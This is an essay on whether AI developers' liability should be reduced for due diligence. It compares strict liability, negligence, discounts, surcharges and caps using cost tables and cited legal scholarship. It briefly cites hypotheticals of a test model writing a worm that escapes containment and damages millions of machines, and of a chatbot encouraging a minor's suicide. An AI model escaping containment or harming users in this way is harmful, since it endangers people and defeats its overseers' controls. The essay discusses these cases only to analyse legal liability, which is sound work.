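# Due-diligence-conditioned liability for developers of high-risk technologies

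## How liability rules take account of precautions

Under due-diligence-conditioned liability, a party that caused harm pays less, or nothing, if it took proper precautions. Versions of the idea appear in football's disciplinary codes, where a club's precautions can affect what it pays for crowd trouble, and in anti-doping rules and the sentencing of companies. Lawyers and legislators now disagree about whether this approach suits frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

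Most of the vocabulary comes from tort law, the branch of private law under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury.

### Strict liability, negligence and the burden of proof

Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm it causes, whatever precautions it took. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) says that a firm that blasts rock with dynamite has a duty not to injure anyone "full stop". If a blast sends a stone through a neighbour's roof, the firm must pay for the damage even if it measured the charge correctly, cleared the area and sounded a siren.

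A driver who knocks down a pedestrian, by contrast, pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. If the pedestrian ran out from behind a van and no careful driver could have stopped, the pedestrian pays the hospital bill. This rule is called negligence, or fault-based liability. "Fault" here means falling short of what a reasonable person would have done, not moral blame, so someone who honestly does his best but doesn't meet that standard is still liable.

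In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) explains that American courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Blasting qualifies, but driving does not because it is common. Shavell thinks it is a mistake to require that the activity be uncommon, and he could find no other country that does so. English strict liability grew out of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a reservoir burst through an abandoned mine shaft and ruined a neighbour's coal mines. The House of Lords made the reservoir's owner pay although he was not at fault.

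Negligence is nevertheless the normal rule, even for cranes and petroleum storage. Ordinary negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, according to the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give a hypothetical example. Researchers at a company test a new model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company may have to pay, but only if its containment measures fell short of reasonable care.

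The burden of proof is the obligation to convince the court on that point. Whoever carries it loses if there isn't enough evidence. In an ordinary driving case, the pedestrian has to show that the driver was, say, going too fast. With no witnesses and no camera, he loses. If the law put the burden on the driver instead, the driver would lose for lack of the same evidence. This matters a good deal for AI, because developers hold most of the evidence about the care they took. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation that wants strict liability for AI catastrophes, argues that victims cannot prove their case with evidence they cannot see.

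### One scale for three rules

It is more useful to treat strict liability and negligence as two ends of a scale than as opposites. Negligence with a reversed burden of proof lies between them.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | What a careful party pays | What the party pays if nobody can prove anything about its care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Harm and its cause | Everything | Everything |
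| Negligence, burden reversed | Harm and its cause | Nothing, if it proves its care | Everything |
| Negligence | Harm, its cause and the lack of care | Nothing | Nothing |

The middle rule gives nearly the same results as ordinary negligence where good records of a party's conduct exist, and nearly the same results as strict liability where they don't.

Ramakrishnan recommends a milder version for AI models that misbehave flagrantly, such as a chatbot that encourages a minor to commit suicide. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, but would not have to. He also discusses the full reversal, under which the developer would have to show that it was probably not negligent. Both versions spare the victim the expense of reconstructing what happened inside the company.

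### Four ways for diligence to enter a rule

In a hypothetical case, a developer's model does $10 million of damage to a hospital's computer systems, and the developer can show that it tested the model thoroughly before release. This evidence could help the developer in four ways.

Taking the required precautions could be a complete defence, so that the developer pays nothing. This is called a due diligence defence if the developer has to prove that it took them. (Taking care has the same effect under ordinary negligence, but there the hospital has to prove that the developer was careless.) A legislature can also create a safe harbour by setting conditions in advance and promising reduced or no liability to anyone who meets them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a safe harbour in which private bodies, supervised by government,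 would certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. Under a complete defence, a developer that falls just short of the standard owes the whole $10 million.

A discount is more gradual. It removes a share of the sanction or the damages, so a 30 per cent discount reduces a careful developer's payment from $10 million to $7 million. A surcharge works in reverse, adding a penalty on top of compensation if a party's precautions fell short. With a $3 million surcharge, a careful developer pays $10 million and a careless one $13 million, compared with $7 million and $10 million under the discount. Under either rule, having taken care saves the developer $3 million once the accident has happened. But a careful developer fully compensates the hospital only under the surcharge.

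Diligence can also be the condition for a narrower protection, such as a cap on what the developer owes or relief from punitive damages. A cap matters only when the damage exceeds it. With a cap of $4 million, the hospital would have to absorb the other $6 million of its loss, but if the damage had been only $3 million, the cap would have made no difference. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish or deter, so relief from them would still leave the hospital with its full $10 million. American courts can award them for outrageous conduct, which under the traditional formula that Ramakrishnan cites includes reckless indifference to the rights of others. A developer that knew of a grave risk and released the model anyway is therefore exposed to them, while one that looked hard for risks and dealt with those it found is much less exposed.

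Finally, diligence can work as a presumption, which changes who must prove what but not the amount of damages. A statute might tell courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if it followed a recognised safety standard, unless the claimant shows otherwise. It might also tell them to presume negligence if a developer kept no safety records. Courts already do something like this informally. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, they treat a company's failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations is usually necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further and argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts there measure negligence against reasonable practice.

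### Compensation, penalties and who is left with the loss

The hospital's $10 million is compensation, which goes to the victim and is meant to cover the victim's loss. A penalty goes to someone else, usually a regulator, the state or a sport's governing body, and its size need not be related to the victim's loss. The same accident can lead to both compensation and a penalty.

Who bears the cost of rewarding diligence depends on whether the reward is a smaller fine or lower compensation. If a regulator cuts a fine by $3 million because the company took good precautions, the regulator or the treasury receives $3 million less and the victim is no worse off. If a court cuts compensation by $3 million for the same reason, the victim receives $3 million less. Negligence is the extreme case, because a company that took reasonable care owes the victim nothing. In the simplest economic model, every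 rational party takes reasonable care, so no one is negligent and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, victims always bear the accident losses.

Shavell (2008) argues in *Liability for Accidents* that victims who cannot recover damages are less badly off than they might seem, because they can buy insurance. Insurance is also a much cheaper way to compensate people. By the estimates he cites, getting one dollar to a victim through the courts costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses. He concludes that the main justification for liability has to be the incentive it creates to reduce risk. His argument assumes that victims can get insurance, which may be unrealistic for a kind of harm that insurers have never had to price.

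Punitive damages fit neither category neatly, because they usually go to the victim but are meant to punish or deter. Without them, the victim's loss is still covered. They can also correct for injurers who escape liability. If victims can trace a certain kind of harm to its source only one time in four, total damages of four times the harm make the injurer's average payment equal to the harm it causes. Excusing diligent parties from punitive damages would remove this correction along with the punishment.

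### Care, activity and the limits of a company's assets

The care level is how much precaution a party takes each time it carries out an activity: how slowly the driver goes, how long the developer tests a model before releasing it. In simple cases strict liability and negligence produce the same care level. Say $90 of precautions would prevent $100 of harm. A strictly liable party spends the $90 because it would otherwise pay $100, and a party under negligence spends it because a court would call the omission unreasonable. If the precautions cost $110, neither party takes them. So strict liability does not generally produce more care than negligence when courts can observe the care taken. The two rules can produce different care levels when courts cannot easily assess a precaution. Shavell's example is a construction firm with an old crane. Under strict liability the firm may well replace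 the crane, since it will pay for any crane accident. Under negligence it might keep the crane, expecting that no victim could prove the need for a new one. His 2008 article also lists research and development as hard for courts to judge, which is a problem for AI because a good part of safety work is research. Courts can also find negligence by mistake, and a party that fears this may take more care than the risk justifies.

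A party's activity level is how often, or on what scale, it carries out an activity. Shavell developed the distinction between care and activity level in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980), using drivers and pedestrians. Under strict liability, a driver pays for every accident he causes, so he will make a trip only if it is worth more to him than the harm he can expect to cause. A careful driver pays for no accidents under negligence, so liability gives him no reason to drive less. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a much longer road to the grocery store because it is prettier. Hardly any court would call that negligent, yet every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. This gap in negligence matters more when more harm remains after everyone has taken reasonable care. The distinction is blurry for AI because releasing a risky model can count as either too much activity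 or too little care, though Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural.

Both ideas assume that the party can pay. A judgment-proof party cannot pay the full damages it may cause, so it is indifferent to the part beyond its assets. Under strict liability, a developer with $5 billion in assets, a figure from one of Ramakrishnan's examples, loses the same $5 billion whether its model causes $5 billion or $200 billion of damage. A precaution that would reduce the larger disaster to $50 billion saves the developer nothing. Shavell concludes that judgment-proof parties take too little care and engage in too much risky activity.

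### The question for frontier developers

A frontier developer can take every precaution a court would call reasonable and still release a model that causes serious harm. One can consistently hold that those precautions should lower a fine but not an injured person's compensation, and much of the disagreement is about compensation.

The intuitive argument against reducing liability for careful developers is that people struck by rubble from blasting, or bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger, expect compensation however careful the blasting firm or the neighbour was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil extends this reasoning to frontier AI. The developer, not the victim, chose to run the risk and collects the profits. Strict liability also already rewards precautions, because a developer pays no damages for accidents it prevents. Reducing liability would reward the same precautions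 twice, and might reward paperwork that only looks like precaution.

The case for taking precautions into account is partly about fairness and partly about incentives. If two companies cause identical accidents, one after years of careful testing and the other after none, it seems wrong to make them pay the same damages. And when the possible harm exceeds everything a developer owns, having fewer accidents no longer reduces its bills proportionately, so the prospect of escaping liability may be the only financial motive left for extra care. Ramakrishnan imagines the general counsel of an AI company, who can tell the firm's leaders under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability, that good safety practice offers some protection against ruin. He also worries that developers would withhold useful things, such as plain answers about safe doses of a common medicine, if they had to pay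 for every misuse. He says he is in the minority among scholars of AI law, most of whom want something stricter than negligence.

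## Economic theory: when a discount strengthens or weakens care

Economists usually treat accident law as a way to keep down the combined cost of precautions and the harm that still happens. They mostly leave out fairness. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, for example, explicitly sets aside how losses are distributed between the parties, along with the cost of running the courts. In this framework, lower damages for careful developers can make developers more careful, but only around the level of care where the discount begins or increases steeply. Past that level, the discount makes further precautions less worth paying for.

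### The accident model

Let x be what a party spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident would do. Society wants the lowest possible value of

x + p(x)H

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. Shavell assumes that each extra dollar of care reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before it. At some level of spending, which economists write as x*, another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, and it makes sense to stop.

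Ramakrishnan describes three safety programmes that an AI developer might adopt. He uses them to discuss a developer that cannot pay for the harm it causes, which he puts at $200 billion. Suppose instead that the harm is $20 billion and that the developer can pay all of it. In millions of dollars:

| Safety measures | Cost of care | Risk of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
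| None | 0 | 2% | 400 | 400 |
| Basic programme | 10 | 1% | 200 | 210 |
| Advanced programme | 50 | 0.5% | 100 | 150 |
| Comprehensive programme | 200 | 0.1% | 20 | 220 |

The advanced programme is best for society. Upgrading to it from the basic programme costs another $40 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. Upgrading again to the comprehensive programme would cost another $150 million and prevent only $80 million more in expected harm.

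These programmes fit Shavell's assumption of diminishing returns. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes the same assumption about spending on AI safety. He bases it on neural scaling laws, the patterns by which a model's errors fall as its training data grow. But his analysis covers only lower-impact failures such as toxic output and unqualified advice. It is much less clear whether the risk of a catastrophe falls as smoothly.

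Under strict liability, the developer pays for its precautions and for all the harm, so minimising its own costs also minimises the total cost to society. It therefore buys the advanced programme without being told to.

A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts regard the advanced programme as reasonable care. A developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes no damages. With only the basic programme, the developer would be liable for all the harm it caused and would face expected costs of $210 million. The comprehensive programme would cost $200 million and bring no further protection, since a developer with the advanced programme already owes nothing. Shavell credits the general proof to Brown (1973).

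Negligence requires more information than strict liability, though. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it also has to determine how much care the developer took and how much would have been best, which means knowing something like the whole table. A court would need the same information to apply a discount for careful developers.

### A reward that depends on having an accident

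Now let the court take a share d(x) off the damages, depending on how much care the developer took. For an 80 per cent discount, d is 0.8. The developer's expected costs become

x + p(x)H − p(x)d(x)H

The first two terms are what the developer would face under strict liability. The last term is the expected discount, the probability of an accident multiplied by the amount the court would deduct.

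A developer receives a discount on damages only if it has an accident, so better precautions make it less likely to benefit. The discount therefore strengthens the incentive to take extra care, compared with strict liability, only where the expected discount rises with care. Since H is fixed, p(x)d(x) must rise. For example, if a precaution halves the risk of an accident, the discount must more than double.

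A flat discount, which every developer gets regardless of how careful it was, always fails this condition. The discounted share of liability stays the same while greater care lowers the risk, so the expected discount falls. With an 80 per cent discount, a developer saves only 20 cents for each dollar of expected harm it prevents.

A threshold discount starts at a set level of care and stays constant above it. It gives developers an extra reason to reach the threshold, because the expected discount jumps from zero to a positive amount there. Above the threshold, it works like a flat discount and weakens the incentive to take more care. Ordinary negligence is the extreme version, with no discount below reasonable care and a 100 per cent discount at or above it. It still produces the right level of care because the threshold is at x*, and spending beyond x* would cost more than the harm it prevented.

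A discount that increases with the level of care must rise steeply to preserve the incentive that strict liability provides. Suppose the discount is 25 per cent for the basic programme, 50 per cent for the advanced one and 75 per cent for the comprehensive one. Upgrading from basic to advanced doubles the discount and halves the risk, so the dollar value of the discount stays the same. The developer therefore gains $60 million from the upgrade, as it would under strict liability. Upgrading from advanced to comprehensive cuts the risk to a fifth of its previous level. To preserve the incentive, the discount would have to rise from 50 to 250 per cent, but it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

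In this example, a discount of 5 per cent with no measures, and of 10, 20 and 100 per cent for the three programmes, would leave the incentive for care unchanged. The expected discount would be $20 million whatever measures the developer takes, so it would amount to a $20 million subsidy for releasing a model.

### Eighty per cent off

The starting point of a discount can matter more than its size. The next table gives the developer's own expected costs, in millions of dollars, under strict liability and under three versions of an 80 per cent discount.

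| Safety measures | Strict liability | 80% off for everyone | 80% off from the basic programme upward | 80% off from the advanced programme upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| Basic programme | 210 | 50 | 50 | 210 |
| Advanced programme | 150 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Comprehensive programme | 220 | 204 | 204 | 204 |
| Developer's choice | Advanced | Basic | Basic | Advanced |

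When everyone gets the discount, the developer drops to the basic programme, because upgrading to the advanced one still costs $40 million but now saves the developer only $20 million in expected damages. Expected harm rises from $100 million to $200 million, and the total cost to society rises from $150 million to $210 million.

Starting the discount at the basic programme might look like a reasonable compromise in a bill, but it leads to the same bad outcome. A developer that would have gone on to the advanced programme under strict liability alone now stops at the basic one, so the discount makes it less careful. The discount does give a developer with no safety measures an overwhelming reason to adopt some, since its expected costs fall from $400 million to $50 million, but strict liability already gave that developer ample reason to act.

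Only the discount that starts at the advanced programme preserves the right choice. It also strengthens the incentive to adopt that programme, since upgrading from the basic programme saves the developer $140 million, compared with $60 million under strict liability. But it weakens the incentive to go further, because moving up to the comprehensive programme would leave the developer $134 million worse off, compared with $70 million under strict liability. This does no damage in the example, where the comprehensive programme isn't worth its cost, but it would if the legislature had underestimated the harm, or if better safety methods appeared later and the threshold didn't change.

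Small discounts are less of a problem when developers must choose between programmes that are far apart in scale. With a flat discount of 30 per cent, upgrading from basic to advanced would cost the developer $40 million and still save it $70 million. The developer would stay with basic only if the discount exceeded 60 per cent. A developer that could adjust its spending dollar by dollar would spend slightly less under any flat discount.

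The example also assumes that all developers face the same costs. Shavell considers what happens when costs differ and the courts cannot tell the developers apart. Suppose a less experienced developer would have to spend $150 million on the advanced programme. Under strict liability it would choose the basic programme, which is the better choice because its total cost is $210 million rather than $250 million. But if liability is cut by 80 per cent for any developer that adopts at least the advanced programme, this developer would pay only $170 million in total by adopting it, so it buys extra precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. A single threshold can therefore lead one company to take too much care while another takes the right amount. Strict liability avoids this because each developer weighs its own precaution costs against the expected harm.

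Care also includes many different precautions. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* points out that the activity level is special only because courts leave it out of the standard of care. Parties will tend to neglect anything else the standard omits, such as safety research. A discount has the same effect on any precaution missing from its list of conditions. Suppose a developer that already has the advanced programme could fund a $10 million research project that would reduce the remaining risk from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. The project would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so a strictly liable developer would fund it. A developer with the 80 per cent discount would save only $4 million in expected liability, and would probably drop the project if research doesn't count towards the discount.

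Logue relies partly on this kind of reasoning in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*. He argues that enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for the harm it causes regardless of fault, can under certain conditions encourage safety innovation better than negligence. He proposes a federal compensation scheme similar to workers' compensation. For financial and legal AI, however, he would apply existing tort rules, together with the special duties that advisers owe their clients.

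### Which models get released

So far we have assumed that the developer will release its model and is only choosing how much care to take. But it also decides whether to release the model at all, and even a well-placed discount distorts that decision.

Under the advanced programme, a release costs society $150 million, of which $50 million is for the programme and $100 million is expected harm. With an 80 per cent discount on liability, the developer pays for the programme and a fifth of the expected harm, or $70 million in total. Victims bear the other $80 million. Suppose the model would earn the developer $100 million before these costs. The developer expects a $30 million profit and releases the model, although society as a whole loses $50 million. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose that $50 million itself and would not release the model.

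In Shavell's model, society gains from one more round of an activity as long as the added benefit exceeds x* + p(x*)H. A strictly liable party bears exactly that cost each time, while a careful party under negligence bears only x*. Under a discount that starts at x*, the careful party's cost is

x* + (1 − d)p(x*)H

which lies between the two. In the example, each release costs the developer $150 million under strict liability, $50 million under negligence and $70 million with the discount. So an 80 per cent discount gives developers nearly as much reason to release too many models as negligence does.

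Shavell assumes that expected harm grows in proportion to activity. This is about right for driving. *Sharing Residual Liability* cites accident statistics in which someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is roughly ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000. The assumption may not fit AI well, since the tenth model with some dangerous capability could add much less risk than the first. Shavell notes that the basic conclusions would hold if the relationship were different.

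For a company that sells a service, the effect works through prices. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers under negligence pay nothing for the pedestrians they injure, so competition keeps fares below the true cost of a ride. People then take too many taxis, which cause too many accidents. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected accident losses and demand falls. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting*, by the economist Polinsky, also considers the number of firms. According to Shavell's account of the paper, courts could not solve the problem by setting each firm's output, because too many firms would still enter the industry. A discount for AI developers could likewise attract companies whose models aren't worth their risk, even if each company met every safety condition.

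The result is different when the victims are the developer's own customers and understand the risk. These customers count the losses they expect to bear as part of the price. With the discount, the developer's $70 million and the customers' $80 million still add up to $150 million, so customers buy the right amount. If customers could also see how risky each developer's model was, they would avoid careless developers, and developers would take proper care without any liability. But if customers know only the average risk, no developer can charge more for being safer than its rivals, so the law has to provide the incentive to take care.

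Tsoy studies a market of this kind, in which an AI provider sells access to competing businesses and only those businesses suffer when the model misbehaves. The provider has some reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it doesn't capture the full benefit. This incentive doesn't protect people who never bought anything from the developer, such as patients at a hospital when an attack disables its computers.

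#### Could more releases be a good thing?

An AI model may also benefit people who never pay for it, so fewer releases aren't necessarily better. Suppose the model that would earn its developer $100 million also brings $60 million of benefits to other people, perhaps through medical research that builds on it. It is then worth $160 million to society, more than its cost of $150 million. A strictly liable developer would still hold it back, while one with the discount would release it.

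*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) considers such benefits and proposes strict but limited liability for the worst AI accidents, similar to the rules for nuclear power. It argues that liability beyond a high cap would probably reduce activity without making developers more careful. This is a real argument for relief, but it supports a cap or a lump-sum payment as much as a discount for diligence.

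Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit others. With a $60 million subsidy, the strictly liable developer would release the model and still have the full incentive to take care. Weil proposes similar subsidies for AI through grants, tax credits and prizes.

Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work. A strictly liable developer would still have a reason to withhold useful answers that someone might misuse, however generous its grants. A subsidy could correct this only by targeting specific capabilities in specific circumstances, which he considers unlikely and hard to administer. His objection is persuasive for everyday requests but weaker for the decision to release a whole model, where a government could at least try to estimate the benefits to others.

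#### Other ways to correct the activity level

A legislature that wants a discount can partly correct the activity level by requiring more care than would otherwise be best. Shavell proved in 1980 that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best negligence standard is above x*, because extra precautions make the activity more expensive and parties carry it out less often. Suppose an additional safety programme costs $100 million and reduces the risk to 0.4 per cent. The total cost to society would be $180 million, $30 million more than with the advanced programme. But if the 80 per cent discount started only at this level, each release would cost the developer $116 million instead of $70 million, and the model that earns $100 million and benefits nobody else would not be released. The higher standard is worth the extra $30 million per released model only if it prevents enough such releases.

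A tax on each release is a cleaner solution. Shavell mentions that negligence combined with a tax on the activity could produce both the right care and the right amount of activity. In the example, an $80 million tax would bring the developer's cost back to $150 million without changing its choice of programme, as long as the tax didn't vary with care. Victims would still bear most of their losses unless the government used the revenue to compensate them.

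The analysis so far has also left out what victims can do. A hospital that expects full compensation for every computer failure has less reason to keep good backups. Courts can address this by refusing damages to careless victims, a rule called contributory negligence. It is harder for them to correct victims' activity levels. Developers will release the right number of models only if they bear all the accident losses, and victims will choose the right level of activity only if they bear all of them too. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can achieve both. A discount that divides the losses gives each side part of the incentive it needs.

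He thinks the law should focus on whichever side's activity matters more. He finds that this explains why courts impose strict liability for keeping wild animals and for very dangerous activities, because the injurer is doing something unusual while the victims are going about their lives. The same reasoning favours strict liability when a frontier model harms strangers, since nobody should be discouraged from going to hospital or using electricity. The reasoning is weaker when the victim is a business that deliberately connected its systems to a model and could have used it less.

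### Full compensation plus a surcharge

A surcharge on top of full compensation and a discount of the same size have different effects before an accident, when the developer is deciding what to spend, even though they reward care equally once an accident has happened.

An 80 per cent discount on $20 billion is worth $16 billion. If the law instead added a $16 billion surcharge for any developer without the advanced programme, a developer with the basic programme would owe $36 billion after an accident. Its expected costs would be $370 million, compared with $150 million with the advanced programme. Upgrading would therefore save it $220 million, compared with $140 million under the discount. The surcharge has more effect because it applies to accidents under the basic programme, which are twice as likely as accidents under the advanced programme, where the discount applies.

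A surcharge that stays the same or falls as care rises never weakens the incentive for care, because more care reduces the probability of having to pay it. A well-placed surcharge also leads to the right release decision, because the careful developer bears the full $150 million and so releases only models worth at least that much.

The danger is that developers will take too much care. Suppose the legislature overestimates how much safety is worthwhile and imposes the surcharge on everyone who lacks the comprehensive programme. The table compares this, in millions of dollars, with an 80 per cent discount that starts at the same level.

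| Safety measures | Surcharge below the advanced programme | Surcharge below the comprehensive programme | 80% off for the comprehensive programme only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 720 | 400 |
| Basic programme | 370 | 370 | 210 |
| Advanced programme | 150 | 230 | 150 |
| Comprehensive programme | 220 | 220 | 204 |
| Developer's choice | Advanced | Comprehensive | Advanced |

The misplaced surcharge pushes the developer into the comprehensive programme, which wastes $70 million on every release. It also keeps some worthwhile models off the market. A model worth $200 million would be worth releasing with the advanced programme, but the developer now faces costs of $220 million and abandons it. A discount with the same misplaced threshold has no effect. The developer can turn down a discount that isn't worth the trouble, unlike a surcharge, so it buys the advanced programme and accepts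 ordinary strict liability.

Shavell describes a similar limit for negligence. If courts set the standard somewhat above the efficient level of care, x*, parties take excessive care to meet it. If the standard is very high, they accept liability instead and choose x*. A surcharge on top of damages makes noncompliance more expensive, so developers will comply with even higher standards before they choose liability.

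Even if the threshold is set correctly, a developer may spend too much on precautions if it fears that a court will misjudge them. A surcharge on all developers, regardless of care, would also encourage overspending. In the example, the developer would move to the comprehensive programme once its total bill for an accident exceeded $37.5 billion. But if the threshold is correct and courts make no mistakes, the size of a surcharge for inadequate care hardly matters, because careful developers never pay it.

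The case for a surcharge is stronger if developers already escape some of their liability. If victims can trace only one accident in four, as in the earlier example of punitive damages, every developer in effect receives a 75 per cent discount. The developer's expected costs would be $60 million with the basic programme and $75 million with the advanced one, so it would choose the basic programme. The $16 billion surcharge for care below the advanced programme would raise the expected cost of the basic programme to $100 million, so the developer would again choose the better, advanced programme. The surcharge would not correct the number of releases, because a careful developer would still bear only half of the $150 million that each release costs society. To correct that number, courts would have to multiply careful developers' damages too.

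All of these figures assume that the developer can pay what it owes. That is a much bigger assumption for the surcharge, under which a careless developer would owe $36 billion, than for the discount, under which a careful one would owe $4 billion.

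## Economic theory: harm larger than the developer can pay

If developers cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, a rule that exempts careful developers from liability can lead to more care than strict liability would. But the exemption has to remove nearly all of their liability, and it works only for precautions that cost less than the developer stands to lose.

### The judgment-proof problem

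Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adapts the basic accident model to parties that cannot pay in full. Let A stand for a party's assets, and suppose they are smaller than the harm H. Under strict liability, the party chooses the level of care that minimises

x + p(x)A

instead of x + p(x)H. Any reduction in risk now saves the party less than it saves society. In Shavell's model, a party with very few assets takes no care at all, and care increases with wealth from there.

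Under negligence, the party can spend x*, the efficient amount, and owe nothing, or spend less and risk losing A. It will comply if x* is lower than the smallest possible value of x + p(x)A. Shavell proved that some parties comply even though they own less than the harm they might cause and would take too little care under strict liability. If courts make no mistakes, taking enough care rules out a ruinous judgment under negligence but only makes one less likely under strict liability. Summers had already made this point, without considering insurance, in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983).

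A negligence rule loses its advantage over strict liability when a party is poor enough. The party then prefers to be negligent and takes the same inadequate care as it would under strict liability.

Economists also disagree about how general negligence's advantage is. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. Money spent on care reduces what victims can collect after an accident, so a party that expects to go bankrupt bears only part of the expense. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence. AI safety programmes cost money, but the effect is probably small for them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that it matters less when accidents are unlikely. If the risk is 1 per cent, a dollar spent on care reduces the expected payment to victims by only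 one cent. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute the usual view that insolvency is less of a problem under negligence.

### A $200 billion accident

Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem to defend negligence for AI. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but a disaster would cost $1 trillion after the safer release and $5 trillion after the more profitable one. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, since it would lose everything in either disaster. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves its chances of persuading a jury that it was careful.

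This incentive is real but limited. Suppose the developer has $500 billion in assets, and the safer release raises its chance of escaping liability by ten percentage points. The developer would give up at most $500 million in profit to choose the safer release, even though that release would reduce expected harm by $40 billion.

Ramakrishnan's second example has three safety programmes, harm of $200 billion and a developer with $5 billion in assets. The table shows expected costs in millions of dollars. An exemption here means the developer owes nothing.

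| Safety measures | Cost to society | Strict liability | Exemption from the advanced programme upward | Exemption for the comprehensive programme only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic programme | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced programme | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive programme | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |
| Cheapest option | Comprehensive | Basic | Advanced | Basic |

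Because the potential harm is so large, the comprehensive programme is now best for society. A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme, because upgrading to the advanced one would cost another $40 million and save it only $25 million. If courts exempt developers from liability when they run at least the advanced programme, the developer upgrades, and expected harm falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

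Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive programme, and that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely the courts' standard of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. His figures support this conclusion only for the advanced programme. If courts exempt only developers with the comprehensive programme, this developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability. It would instead keep the basic programme and risk its assets, which costs it $60 million. No rule that applies only after an accident could change that choice, because a 1 per cent risk of losing $5 billion has an expected cost of at most $50 million.

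With an exemption, a developer would prefer the comprehensive programme only if it had more than $30 billion in assets. With more than $37.5 billion, it would adopt that programme even under strict liability. For the advanced programme, the exemption is enough to secure adoption once a developer has more than $4 billion, and strict liability is enough above $8 billion. In this example, then, negligence does better than strict liability only for developers whose assets fall within certain ranges.

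An exemption that makes a poor developer more careful can make a rich one less careful. Under strict liability, a developer with $100 billion would choose the comprehensive programme, at an expected cost of $300 million. If the law exempted developers that ran at least the advanced programme, this developer would switch to the advanced programme and pay only $50 million. Expected harm would rise from $200 million to $1 billion.

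The exemption also does nothing to prevent releases that aren't worth their risk. With the advanced programme, each release costs society $1.05 billion, but the exempt developer pays $50 million of that, so it would release a model that earned only $100 million. Strict liability is hardly better at preventing such releases, since the developer would pay $60 million out of $2.01 billion.

Finally, the argument for negligence assumes there will be a trial. Weil points out that some disasters could leave no working legal system, and that nobody can sue over human extinction. A developer gains nothing from a legal defence if it expects that no court will hear the case.

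### Discounts too small to notice

A percentage discount does little for a developer that could not pay the full bill. After an accident that causes $200 billion in harm, a developer with an 80 per cent discount still owes $40 billion, eight times what it owns. The next table compares the effects of offering different kinds of relief to developers with at least the advanced programme.

| Relief | Amount owed | Amount the developer can pay | Its expected cost with the advanced programme | Its choice |
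|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 billion | $5 billion | $75 million | Basic |
| 80% discount | $40 billion | $5 billion | $75 million | Basic |
| 97.5% discount | $5 billion | $5 billion | $75 million | Basic |
| 98% discount | $4 billion | $4 billion | $70 million | Basic |
| $1 billion cap | $1 billion | $1 billion | $55 million | Advanced |
| Full exemption | Nothing | Nothing | $50 million | Advanced |

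A discount makes no difference to the developer until it passes 97.5 per cent. Even then, the basic programme remains cheaper at $60 million until the discount passes 99 per cent.

A $1 billion cap equals a 99.5 per cent discount for this accident, but the two differ for smaller ones. If a model did $800 million of damage, the developer would owe all of it under the cap and only $4 million under the discount. The cap thus preserves the incentive to prevent accidents that the developer can pay for, and it fully compensates the victims of those accidents.

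However, the cap has to depend on precautions. If every developer were entitled to it, this developer's costs would be $20 million with either no safety measures or the basic programme, and still $55 million with the advanced programme. The developer would therefore have no financial reason to adopt either programme.

A surcharge doesn't improve safety when the harm is larger than the developer can pay, because a developer that has $5 billion and already owes $200 billion cannot lose any more. When the developer can pay, a surcharge does more for safety than an equal discount.

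The objection that relief from liability comes at victims' expense is weaker for an accident of this size. Under strict liability, victims would share the developer's $5 billion and recover 2.5 cents per dollar of losses. Under the cap, they would recover half a cent per dollar, but the accident would be half as likely.

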